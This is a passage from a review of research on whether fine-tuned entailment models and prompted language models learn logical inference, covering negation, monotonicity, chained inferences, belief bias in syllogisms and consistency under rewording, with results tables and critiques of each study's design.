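| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 72.0 | −5.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 71.7 | 93.5 | 66.1 | −6.7 |

Before retraining, which took only a few minutes, BERT scored 47.3% on logic and 62.8% on monotonicity. Inoculation results like this are usually interpreted as a sign of gaps in the original training data. But keeping the loss on MultiNLI small depended on carefully selecting the model version. Richardson and colleagues note that other versions often lost much of what they had learned.

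The monotonicity fragments are also easier than they look. Decomposable Attention scored 93.5% even though it ignores word order and so can't use information about which words belong to which quantifier. Most of the pairs must be solvable without that information. A small network that saw only the premises scored 57.4%, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most common label, so the generated premises also contain clues to the label. BERT learned the fragments quickly and scored 97.8%, but it could have done so without learning to infer the direction of an inference from sentence structure.

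### New nouns under "not"

Geiger and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a network learns the rule. If the test pairs were chosen at random, a network could pass by memorising that, for instance, replacing "plants" with "flowers" produces an entailment when "not" is present. They therefore divided MoNLI's negated pairs so that no noun replaced in the test pairs was also replaced in the training pairs.

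They describe this test as "hard, but fair". It is hard because memorising pairs of nouns doesn't help, but fair because the network could already have learned everything it needs. Its scores on affirmative pairs show that it has learned which of the test nouns is more general, and the new training pairs show how "not" affects other nouns with the same relation.

| Network | SNLI before | SNLI after | Negated pairs before | Negated pairs after |
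|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

All four networks passed, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. Conflicting labels can't explain why the other networks lost accuracy, because SNLI and MoNLI use the same definitions and BERT did well on both. The older networks seem to have overwritten what they had learned from SNLI, so the outcome of inoculation depends on the network as well as the data.

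BERT's result is strong evidence that it could have learned this use of "not" but that training on SNLI had not required it to. Pretraining was essential, since a BERT without it scored 62.3% on the held-out nouns, while one that was pretrained but never trained on SNLI scored 96.7%. BERT apparently learned from pretraining which nouns are more general, and from the MoNLI pairs how to use that knowledge.

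However, the networks not trained on SNLI saw only negated pairs, in which the entailed sentence always has the more specific noun. They could score this well by learning that one rule, without learning that "not" reverses the direction of entailment. The BERT model trained on both SNLI and the negated pairs probably did not rely on this rule alone, because its SNLI score stayed stable and SNLI's entailed hypotheses are usually more general than their premises.

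A network can also pass the test by reversing its answer whenever "not" appears anywhere in the sentence, without working out which words "not" applies to. CBOW, which ignores word order, scored 95.5%.

### Two reversals after training on one

That simple rule fails for some sentences in MED. Yanaka and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI and HELP. HELP contains about 36,000 computer-generated monotonicity pairs, including 21,192 downward inferences and 7,784 upward ones. The row for other upward pairs is calculated from the published figures.

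| MED pairs | Number | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 3,270 | 22.8 | 70.3 |
| Upward | 1,820 | 82.7 | 76.0 |
| Upward because two reversals cancel | 240 | 74.2 | 28.7 |
| Other upward pairs | 1,580 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Non-monotone | 292 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| All | 5,382 | 44.7 | 71.6 |

Training on HELP made BERT much more sensitive to direction. The sum of its upward and downward accuracies, which would be about 100% if it ignored the position of an edit, rose from 105.5% to 146.3%. Clues in the hypotheses alone can't explain the gain on downward pairs, because a BERT trained on the same data without premises got only 30.5% of them right.

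The lower score on upward pairs comes almost entirely from sentences with two reversals. BERT probably reversed its answer once whenever it saw a negative word, however many there were, and so treated these pairs as downward. Since it gets 70.3% of downward pairs right, it should then get about 29.7% of the doubly reversed pairs right, and it got 28.7%. The two groups contain different sentences, so the match may be partly luck, but the drop from 74.2% would be hard to explain if BERT had learned to track how reversals combine.

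The improvement was also uneven across constructions. Accuracy on downward inferences with conditionals such as "if" rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%. Training on HELP weakened BERT's preference for shorter hypotheses, but BERT didn't learn the right rule. Accuracy on upward pairs with "or" rose from 4.2% to 32.3%, but accuracy on downward pairs with "or" fell from 80.4% to 40.6%.

In a second experiment, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on only upward or only downward pairs from HELP. The more upward pairs it saw, the better it did on upward inferences and the worse it did on downward ones. Training on downward pairs had the opposite effect. This is weak evidence against the model, since nothing in a set of purely upward pairs suggests that the direction can change. They also trained BERT on 5,000 pairs with different proportions of the two directions. Once more than half the pairs were downward,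 it was more accurate on downward inferences than on upward ones.

They conclude that accuracy depends solely on which direction is more common in the training data. That is too strong, because the accuracies for the two directions add up to 146.3%, and a network that followed the majority would again have a sum of about 100%.

### Teaching the direction separately

Rozanova and colleagues first trained RoBERTa only to identify whether a position in a sentence was upward or downward. They marked the position by replacing the edited phrase in HELP's sentences with "x". In "Every x laughed", for example, the position is downward. RoBERTa reached an F1 score of about 98% on sentences it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it on HELP's ordinary inference pairs.

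| Extra training for RoBERTa | MoNLI, affirmative | MoNLI, negated | MED, upward | MED, downward | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.2 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 25.8 | 94.1 |
| simple monotonicity fragment | 92.7 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 65.7 | not given |
| HELP | 94.7 | 98.7 | 64.5 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| directions, then HELP | 98.8 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 85.1 | 81.0 |

After training on HELP, RoBERTa scored above 94% on both types of MoNLI pair, so it must have learned that "not" changes the answer, and not just that more specific nouns are always entailed. Learning the directions first made little further difference, as RoBERTa's upward and downward accuracies on MED add up to about 150% with or without this step.

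RoBERTa could identify directions in HELP's sentences but still misjudged about a third of MED's upward pairs. It may not have used its knowledge of direction when judging inferences, or MED's sentences may have been too different from HELP's for that knowledge to carry over. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Rozanova and colleagues report larger gains for BERT, but their BERT scored only 41% on SNLI, the corpus it was originally trained on, so something was probably wrong with its setup.

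Their results also help answer whether training on a fragment improves performance outside it, which Richardson and colleagues left open. Training on the simple monotonicity fragment, which has a tiny vocabulary, raised the sum of RoBERTa's two MED accuracies from 108% to 140%. This was most of the improvement that HELP gave, so RoBERTa had learned something that applied to much more varied English.

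RoBERTa's scores all fell when the harder fragment was added to its training data, but this looks like the result of a failed training run rather than a harmful effect of harder examples. The model scored exactly 50% on both types of MoNLI pair, which is what it would get by giving every pair the same answer. Its MED scores, 35.4% upward and 61.8% downward, are close to what it would get by always answering "entailment".

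Training on HELP lowered RoBERTa's MultiNLI score by more than 11 points. A model can learn monotonicity with a smaller loss. In the experiments on longer sentences below, BERT lost only 0.2 to 0.6 points when trained on synthetic pairs mixed with MultiNLI.

### New combinations of familiar parts

BERT's trouble with two reversals could still be due to distribution shift if HELP contained few examples of them. But the same explanation could be given for any failure, since a test can always include a combination that the training data lacked. It is more useful to ask whether the network can handle new combinations of parts it has already seen.

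In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) generated data to test whether models can handle new combinations of quantifiers and edits. They used four upward quantifiers, such as "some" and "at least three", four downward ones, such as "no" and "few", and seven types of edit, such as adding an adjective or a relative clause. The smallest training set paired one quantifier with every type of edit and every quantifier with one type of edit. They tested the models on the remaining combinations.

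A network might learn from "some" that deleting "small" from "small dogs" makes a phrase more general, and from a sentence pair with different nouns that "no" reverses inferences. Together, these two facts are enough to judge the inference from "No dogs ran" to "No small dogs ran". BERT got about 75% of such new combinations of quantifiers and edits right. When the training data also included one more upward and one more downward quantifier with every type of edit, its accuracy on combinations with the other quantifiers rose to 100%. BERT had evidently learned which quantifiers behave alike and could generalize from one to another.

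The networks did not keep this ability when the sentences changed slightly. Accuracy fell significantly when both sentences began with an extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", and fell further with an opening phrase such as "Near the shore". Neither addition affects the inference. The training sentences had all begun with a quantifier, and Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the networks were classifying pairs by their opening words.

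BERT had seen many sentences with opening adverbs during pretraining, so such sentences were unfamiliar only within this task. Distribution shift therefore explains when BERT failed, but a network that had learned the meaning of "several" shouldn't need to relearn it after "Slowly".

BERT did even worse with quantifiers inside relative clauses, as in "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". In training, it had seen every quantifier in simple sentences but only some of them in sentences of this type. On the others, its accuracy was barely above chance. The training data had shown both what each quantifier does and how such sentences work, so this test was fairer than one using a construction BERT had never seen, and failing it is more serious.

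Yanaka and colleagues also varied how deeply the clauses were nested. A sentence of depth 1 has no embedded clause, and each further level adds one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Depth of test sentences | BERT trained on depths 1 and 2 | The same with MultiNLI | BERT trained on depths 1 to 3 | The same with MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
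| 3 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 46.8 | 77.9 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 41.2 | 53.5 | 42.4 |

BERT could partly handle sentences one level deeper than those it had trained on, though its accuracy varied by about ten points between training runs. It couldn't handle sentences two levels deeper. People would struggle with many of these sentences too, such as the depth-3 sentence "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed", so failures at depth 5 are weak evidence that BERT reasons differently from people.

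In the reverse experiment, BERT trained only on sentences of depth 3 scored 100% on new sentences of that depth but 49.6% on sentences of depth 1, such as "Some dogs ran". A person who could reason about the long sentences would find the short ones trivial. BERT had not learned to build up the meaning of long sentences from smaller parts.

Adding MultiNLI to the training data made BERT less accurate on deeper sentences. The new errors tended to occur when an entailed hypothesis contained a phrase missing from the premise. The word-overlap shortcut BERT learned from MultiNLI apparently interfered with what it had learned from the new pairs.

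### Chains of two inferences

Whether a network passes can depend on which cases are left out of its training, as chains of two inferences show. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) uses chains whose first step depends on a verb. "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails that a boy was playing a guitar, but the same sentence with "hoped" does not. The second step is an ordinary inference, such as from "boy" to "kid". The original premise entails the final hypothesis only if both steps are valid.

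They trained BERT on the two steps separately, using 30 verbs and sentence pairs from SICK, then tested it on the chains. They also asked crowdworkers to judge 960 of the chains. The fourth column of the table shows the scores of a network that uses only the verb.

| First step | Second step | Correct label for the chain | Verb only | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | valid | entailment | 100 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
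| valid | invalid | non-entailment | 0 | 8.9 | 98.8 |
| invalid | valid | non-entailment | 100 | 100.0 | 44.9 |
| invalid | invalid | non-entailment | 100 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

BERT behaved almost exactly like a network that uses only the verb. Its training did not discourage this, because every premise with a verb like "realize" came with a hypothesis that repeated the embedded sentence, so the answer was always "entailment". People had no trouble with the cases that BERT got wrong, but they often wrongly accepted a claim that someone in the premise merely believed.

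Adding examples of full chains with four verbs like "realize" raised BERT's accuracy on the whole test to 100%. BERT may have memorised sentences. The 30,000 chains combine 30 verbs with the same 1,000 sentence pairs, so BERT could learn the answer to a chain with "realize" from the corresponding chain with "know". A perfect score on the chains is also suspicious because BERT got only 89.1% of new examples of the second step right. Accuracy also improved when the researchers left the second step out of the separate training. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that BERT was matching familiar patterns rather than combining the two steps, and the repeated sentences make that more plausible.

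In *SETI*, Fu and Frank (2023) tested larger versions of six pretrained networks, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on the same types of inference. When they trained the networks only on the two separate steps, RoBERTa and ALBERT got nearly all the chains right, even with new sentences. BERT's failure in the earlier study was therefore not a general limit of this type of network.

In another of their tests, all six networks scored about 50%. The training data contained only two types of chain: those where both steps were valid and those where neither was. The test contained only chains with one valid step. Several rules fit the training data perfectly but score differently on the test:

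| Rule for answering "entailment" | Accuracy in training | Valid first step only | Valid second step only | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first step is valid | 100 | wrong | right | 50 |
| The second step is valid | 100 | right | wrong | 50 |
| Both steps are valid | 100 | right | right | 100 |
| At least one step is valid | 100 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The training chains do not favor the third rule over the others. A network could choose correctly only by using what it had already learned about English, so this test is hard but not fair in Geiger and colleagues' sense. Most of the networks improved drastically after training on just one example of each of the two missing types. This suggests that they could already evaluate both steps and only needed to learn how to combine the answers.

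A test can also be too easy. In another version, Fu and Frank showed the networks full chains only with verbs like "realize", and showed verbs like "hope" only in the separate first step. The networks then scored 100% on chains with "hope", but they could get these right from the verb alone, because "hope" had always come with the label "non-entailment". When Fu and Frank instead held out chains with "realize" and an invalid second step, the networks did much worse, because the verb now suggested the wrong answer.

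As a check, Fu and Frank mixed all the pairs and split them at random, so that every type of chain appeared in training. Accuracy was then close to 100% in most of the tests and above 80% in the rest. The networks could therefore learn the chains, and their low scores on some of the tests without the random split came from what the researchers had left out of the training data.

### Building the rules into the system

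Engineers can supply the rules directly if a network does not learn them reliably from examples. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that follows MacCartney and Manning's procedure. A version of GPT-2 predicts how each phrase of the hypothesis relates to the premise, a separate parser supplies the monotonicity directions, and fixed rules combine these into an inference label.

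The system trained only on SNLI, which labels whole sentences and not the steps, so it learned by trial and error, with a reward when its steps led to the right label. A wrong step can also lead to the right label, so during training the system used WordNet to look for more plausible steps.

Feng's system scored 66.7% on MED and 87.8% on MoNLI, compared with 45.9% and 53.0% for BERT trained on the same corpus. It was slightly less accurate than BERT on SNLI, at 87.5% compared with 90.1%. BERT scored higher than Feng's system on MED after training on HELP, but Feng's system had seen no examples written to teach monotonicity.

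Feng and colleagues' system needed one type of extra training data. SNLI uses the label "neutral" both when the hypothesis is more specific than the premise and when the two are unrelated. Negation turns the first relation into entailment but not the second, so the system's rules depend on telling them apart. Feng and colleagues therefore added entailment pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped, to teach the system what a more specific hypothesis looks like. Without these pairs, its accuracy on MED fell from 66.7% to 54.7%.

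Feng and colleagues also ran the 2020 test on new combinations of quantifiers and edits, using the smallest training set. One version of BERT received the parser's information about direction as extra input.

| System | New combinations | With an opening adverb | With an opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.2 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| BERT with direction marks | 65.4 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Natural-logic system | 95.1 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

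Giving BERT the monotonicity directions didn't improve its score on new combinations, and teaching them to RoBERTa hardly improved its inferences. The natural-logic system did far better, probably because its design forces it to use the directions. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because BERT received the directions only after its last layer and had little opportunity to combine them with the rest of the sentence.

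The opening adverb "Slowly" also reduced the natural-logic system's accuracy by 34 points, although it has no effect on the rules. The errors must come from the rules' inputs, either GPT-2's judgements about the phrases or the parser's analysis of the sentence.

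## The same tests on prompted language models

A prompted language model is given the sentences and a plain-language question, and it answers without fine-tuning on NLI labels. The clues that crowdworkers left in MultiNLI should therefore affect it less, though its pretraining data may have included the corpus. That data contains far more varied English than any NLI corpus. If such models fail the same tests, the shortage of downward inferences in MultiNLI can't be the whole explanation. They fail some of them. For instance, five prompted models labelled about a tenth of mathematical contradictions differently when the two sentences were swapped.

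### Familiar facts

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a set of sentence pairs that name the same two things and differ only in the verb phrase. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the other way round. Each prompt included four worked examples, because the models did little better than guessing without them.

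The researchers suspected that models accept a hypothesis when they recognise it as a fact. They asked each model separately whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premises with random ones about the same people or things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The researchers checked the new pairs by hand and found that only about a tenth were still entailments. Yet LLaMA accepted a hypothesis 1.9 times as often if it had called it true, GPT-3.5 2.2 times as often and PaLM 2.0 times as often.

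This habit helps when the entailed hypotheses are known facts and hurts when they aren't. The table gives the models' 2023 scores on the original pairs, scaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect performance is 100. "Agrees" means the hypothesis is familiar and entailed, or unfamiliar and not entailed.

| Model | Real names, familiarity agrees with label | Real names, disagrees | Placeholders, agrees | Placeholders, disagrees |
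|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap because they made the facts harder to recognise. Swapping in other real names also affected GPT-3.5, which recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, although the names don't change the correct answer.

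Levy/Holt's usual question, "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", partly explains the errors, since a person might also say yes to a well-known fact. But telling the models to ignore facts from their training data made little difference. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so their tendency to answer from those facts doesn't come from instruction tuning. This is a clear case of unfaithful reasoning, and distribution shift is a poor explanation for errors on short, ordinary sentences about rice and Texas.

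*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) adds that familiarity misleads a model only when the premise isn't a known fact. If the premise is true, a valid inference leads to a true hypothesis, so checking whether the hypothesis is true tends to give the right answer. A procedure based on this observation improved two models' scores on Levy/Holt and made the models less dependent on familiarity.

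More recent models still check facts without being asked to. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions about beliefs that the prompt attributed to someone. The truth of the belief was irrelevant, but fact-checking was the most common strategy in the models' written reasoning. Requiring it lowered accuracy on false claims, and forbidding it raised accuracy for every model when the prompt used the verb "believe". Because the researchers changed the strategy directly, these results are better evidence than a correlation that fact-checking affects the answers.

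### Common words

The models in the 2023 study also favoured hypotheses with common verbs. When McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholders, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis if its verb phrase was more common than the premise's. More general verbs tend to be more common, as "run" is more common than "sprint".

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, measured this relationship in WordNet and found that general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs below them. They also fine-tuned four language models on further inference data and tested them on Levy/Holt. The table gives the models' AUC scores (higher is better) before and after this training.

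| Model | Frequency agrees with label, before → after | Frequency disagrees, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens the ability to reason from common words to rare ones. But the scores they report on those pairs hardly changed, and two of the four rose slightly. Fine-tuning mostly improved scores on pairs where word frequency already pointed to the correct answer, so the smaller models seem to have learned to rely more on frequency.

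A model that relies on frequency should be right in upward contexts and wrong in downward ones, where the entailed sentence has the more specific and usually rarer word. BERT's errors on MoNLI's negated pairs followed that pattern. Prompted models that rely on frequency should make the same errors under "not", but neither study tested this prediction.

### Syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions

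A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. People tend to reject such arguments and to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models available in 2025 for belief bias, which they measured as accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where the two conflict. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises swapped, and one with both. The correct answer was the same for all four versions.

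The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the bias each model would have if its acceptance rates for valid and invalid syllogisms did not depend on their conclusions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same answer on all four versions (%) | Published belief bias (points) | Expected without any effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.0 | +0.9 | 0 |
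| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 89.0 | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 71.9 | +12.5 | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 66.2 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 69.0 | −13.7 | −25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 75.0 | +46.9 | +43 |

Much of the published bias comes from counting nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which means that most valid syllogisms in the set have "unbelievable" conclusions. A model that rejected every syllogism would be right on 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree, but on only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. It would show a belief bias of 52 points even if belief had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. That also explains why it gave the same answer to all four versions more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

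Whether a conclusion is believable still seems to affect several weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B each have about 10 points more belief bias than expected, although Gemma's published figure is negative because it accepted too many arguments. The best models had almost no belief bias. Six of the 14 scored above 95%, and swapping real words for nonsense rarely changed their answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.1% when models were given four worked examples, but a test across all the prompting methods showed no significant difference.

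A competition on syllogisms in 2026 used a better balanced design. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, the data set had 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule, in which the content effect measures how much accuracy depends on validity and plausibility:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

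*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) greatly reduced the content effect by rewriting each syllogism as an abstract structure before judging it. The same change might help with familiar facts, because it removes recognisable content and keeps the logical relation.

Models can also keep accepting a conclusion after new information has weakened it. *DERELAB* (2026) found a significant bias of this kind in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly classified the information as weakening the conclusion but, in the same reply, still answered "yes" when asked whether the conclusion followed. Changing the order of the two questions changed the answers. The bias was smaller in a version of Qwen3-32B that reasoned at length first.

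### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a rewording test for recent models called CRTBench. It has 350 families, each with one base question and four reformulations, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". One base question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", adds that rain is falling and asks whether the ground is wet. Its reformulations are:

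- contraposition: the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"
- double negation: the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- negation flip: the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", so the correct answer is "no"
- passive voice: the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

Other families replace "all" and "some" with equivalent wordings, or use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "at least one is not". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026. Each of the last five columns of the table shows how often a model answered both the base question and one type of reformulation correctly.

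| Model | Base question | All five | Passive | Negation flip | Quantifier rewrite | Double negation | Contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
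| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 83.1 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 98.9% to 60.3% is less dramatic than it looks, because an all-correct score falls as versions are added, just as a fooling rate rises with the number of rewrites. The published figures imply that the model answered about 91% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all five versions right in about 62% of families (0.91⁵).

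The error rate depended on the type of reformulation. GPT-5.4-mini failed on 80 of 290 contrapositions and 54 of 350 double negations, but on only 4 of 300 passives. Simple rewording overturned roughly 3% to 6% of correct verdicts in fine-tuned entailment models, so the result on passives suggests that prompted models have become more stable. However, CRTBench's questions are simpler than MultiNLI's, and a program could generate them from templates.

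Some of the items don't match their labels. In a family about whether cats are mammals, the item labelled contrapositive is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The base question contains no conditional, so it has no contrapositive. The item labelled passive in that family isn't passive. Even a genuine contraposition can make the question harder, because the model must reason backwards from "it is raining" to "the ground is wet". The score for contraposition therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and the difficulty of the inference.

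### More reasoning

High reasoning effort, which makes a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers, raised GPT-5.4-mini's all-correct score from 60.3% to 85.4%. Asking the model to think step by step raised the score only to 61.7%.

GPT-5.4's total stayed at 86.6% because large gains and losses cancelled out. Its all-correct score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, which includes questions with three negations in a row. It also rose from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

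All 119 of GPT-5.4's errors on the quantifier questions were "cannot be determined" answers. It gave that answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, so rewording was not the main problem. Gu and Chen think the model became too cautious about inferences involving "all" and "some". There may sometimes have been a reason for this caution, since "All unicorns are white" implies "Some unicorns are white" in traditional logic but not in modern logic. If some of the questions depend on this convention, longer reasoning could lead a model to apply the modern rule and reject the expected answer.

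The gain on nested negation suggests that GPT-5.4 had already learned the rule for "not" but applied it unreliably when it had to answer at once. The comparable remedy for fine-tuned entailment models was more training data, while GPT-5.4 improved without new examples when it could take more steps before answering.

### Questions with "not"

CRTBench's negation flips are also ambiguous. "Is the ground not wet?" can be a neutral question or an invitation to agree that it is wet. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measured how much such wording matters. It tested 29 models, mostly with reasoning turned off, on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir is probably going to be at the party" entails "Savir might be at the party".

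Hasan and colleagues asked some negative questions in two forms, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on those with "not". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not", so it probably treated them as requests for agreement, as many English speakers would. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity confuses models, but a confused model would score near 50%.

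The main measure is the lower of two scores: a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no". Only nine models scored above 50%. Several small models clearly had a fixed preference for one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, for instance, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones when the question contained no negation.

However, some of the benchmark's expected answers are doubtful, which complicates the results for the strongest models. Given "Savir might be at the party", the expected answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is "yes". But the premise leaves open whether his attendance is probable, so the benchmark scores a neutral pair as a contradiction. Opus 4.7 gave the expected answer to 24.8% of the negated questions about invalid inferences, which lowered its overall result to 57.0%.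 On questions without negation, it accepted 89.2% of the valid inferences and rejected 87.0% of the invalid ones.

To draw inferences from a negated sentence, a model must also identify which words "not" applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", for instance, "not" applies to "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested this with two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. The prompt contained ten examples and no instructions, so the models had to infer the task from the examples.

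| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the words it applies to | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around those words | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give only the last of those words | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark every word with 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when it had to copy out the right words, but only 32.6% when it had to give just the last of them. Since the longer answer already includes that last word, the low scores must partly reflect trouble with the answer format or with guessing the task. The 76.0% is well above the baseline and suggests that the model had learned something about the scope of "not", but copying out words doesn't test inference.

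### Consistency in token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can test its consistency without asking it any questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* did this in September 2026 for 12 models that had only been through pretraining. One of its rules is that if "A Golden Retriever is a dog" is acceptable, then "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" must be too. If the model finds these acceptable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that it obeys the rule is:

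1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

A model passes if the result is above 0.75, the value it would get if both probabilities were 0.5. The method first adjusts each word's probability for the number of plausible alternatives, since a good word may have a low probability when many others would also fit.

| Models, smallest → largest | Implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M → 12B | 79.7 → 45.2 | 81.0 → 40.4 | 18.5 → 19.2 |
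| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 68.7 → 50.0 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 82.8 → 64.1 | 76.4 → 56.4 | 17.2 → 20.9 |

The largest model in each family passed less often than the smallest on both implication and transitivity. The researchers point out that this doesn't make it worse at reasoning. Suppose that a small model has p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.3, while a larger one has p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.5. The small model scores 0.79 and passes, while the larger one scores 0.55 and fails, even though it gives both true statements a higher probability. A model can satisfy an implication by giving its "if" part a low probability, just as BERT became more consistent by predicting contradiction less often.

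Word choice probably explains part of the trend. After "A Golden Retriever is a", people are much more likely to write "dog" than "mammal". The smallest Gemma model gave the general statement an average probability 0.17 higher than the specific one, while the largest gave it an average probability 0.24 lower. A model that predicts human writing better may therefore break the rule more often, even if it correctly classifies Golden Retrievers as mammals.

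To pass the negation test, a model must accept exactly one of a statement and its negated version. No model passed on more than about 23% of the examples, and size made little difference among the models tested, which had at most 14 billion parameters. A model can fail by accepting both versions, which would suggest that it ignores "not", or by rejecting both. The pass rates alone don't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

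### Repeated tries and close variants

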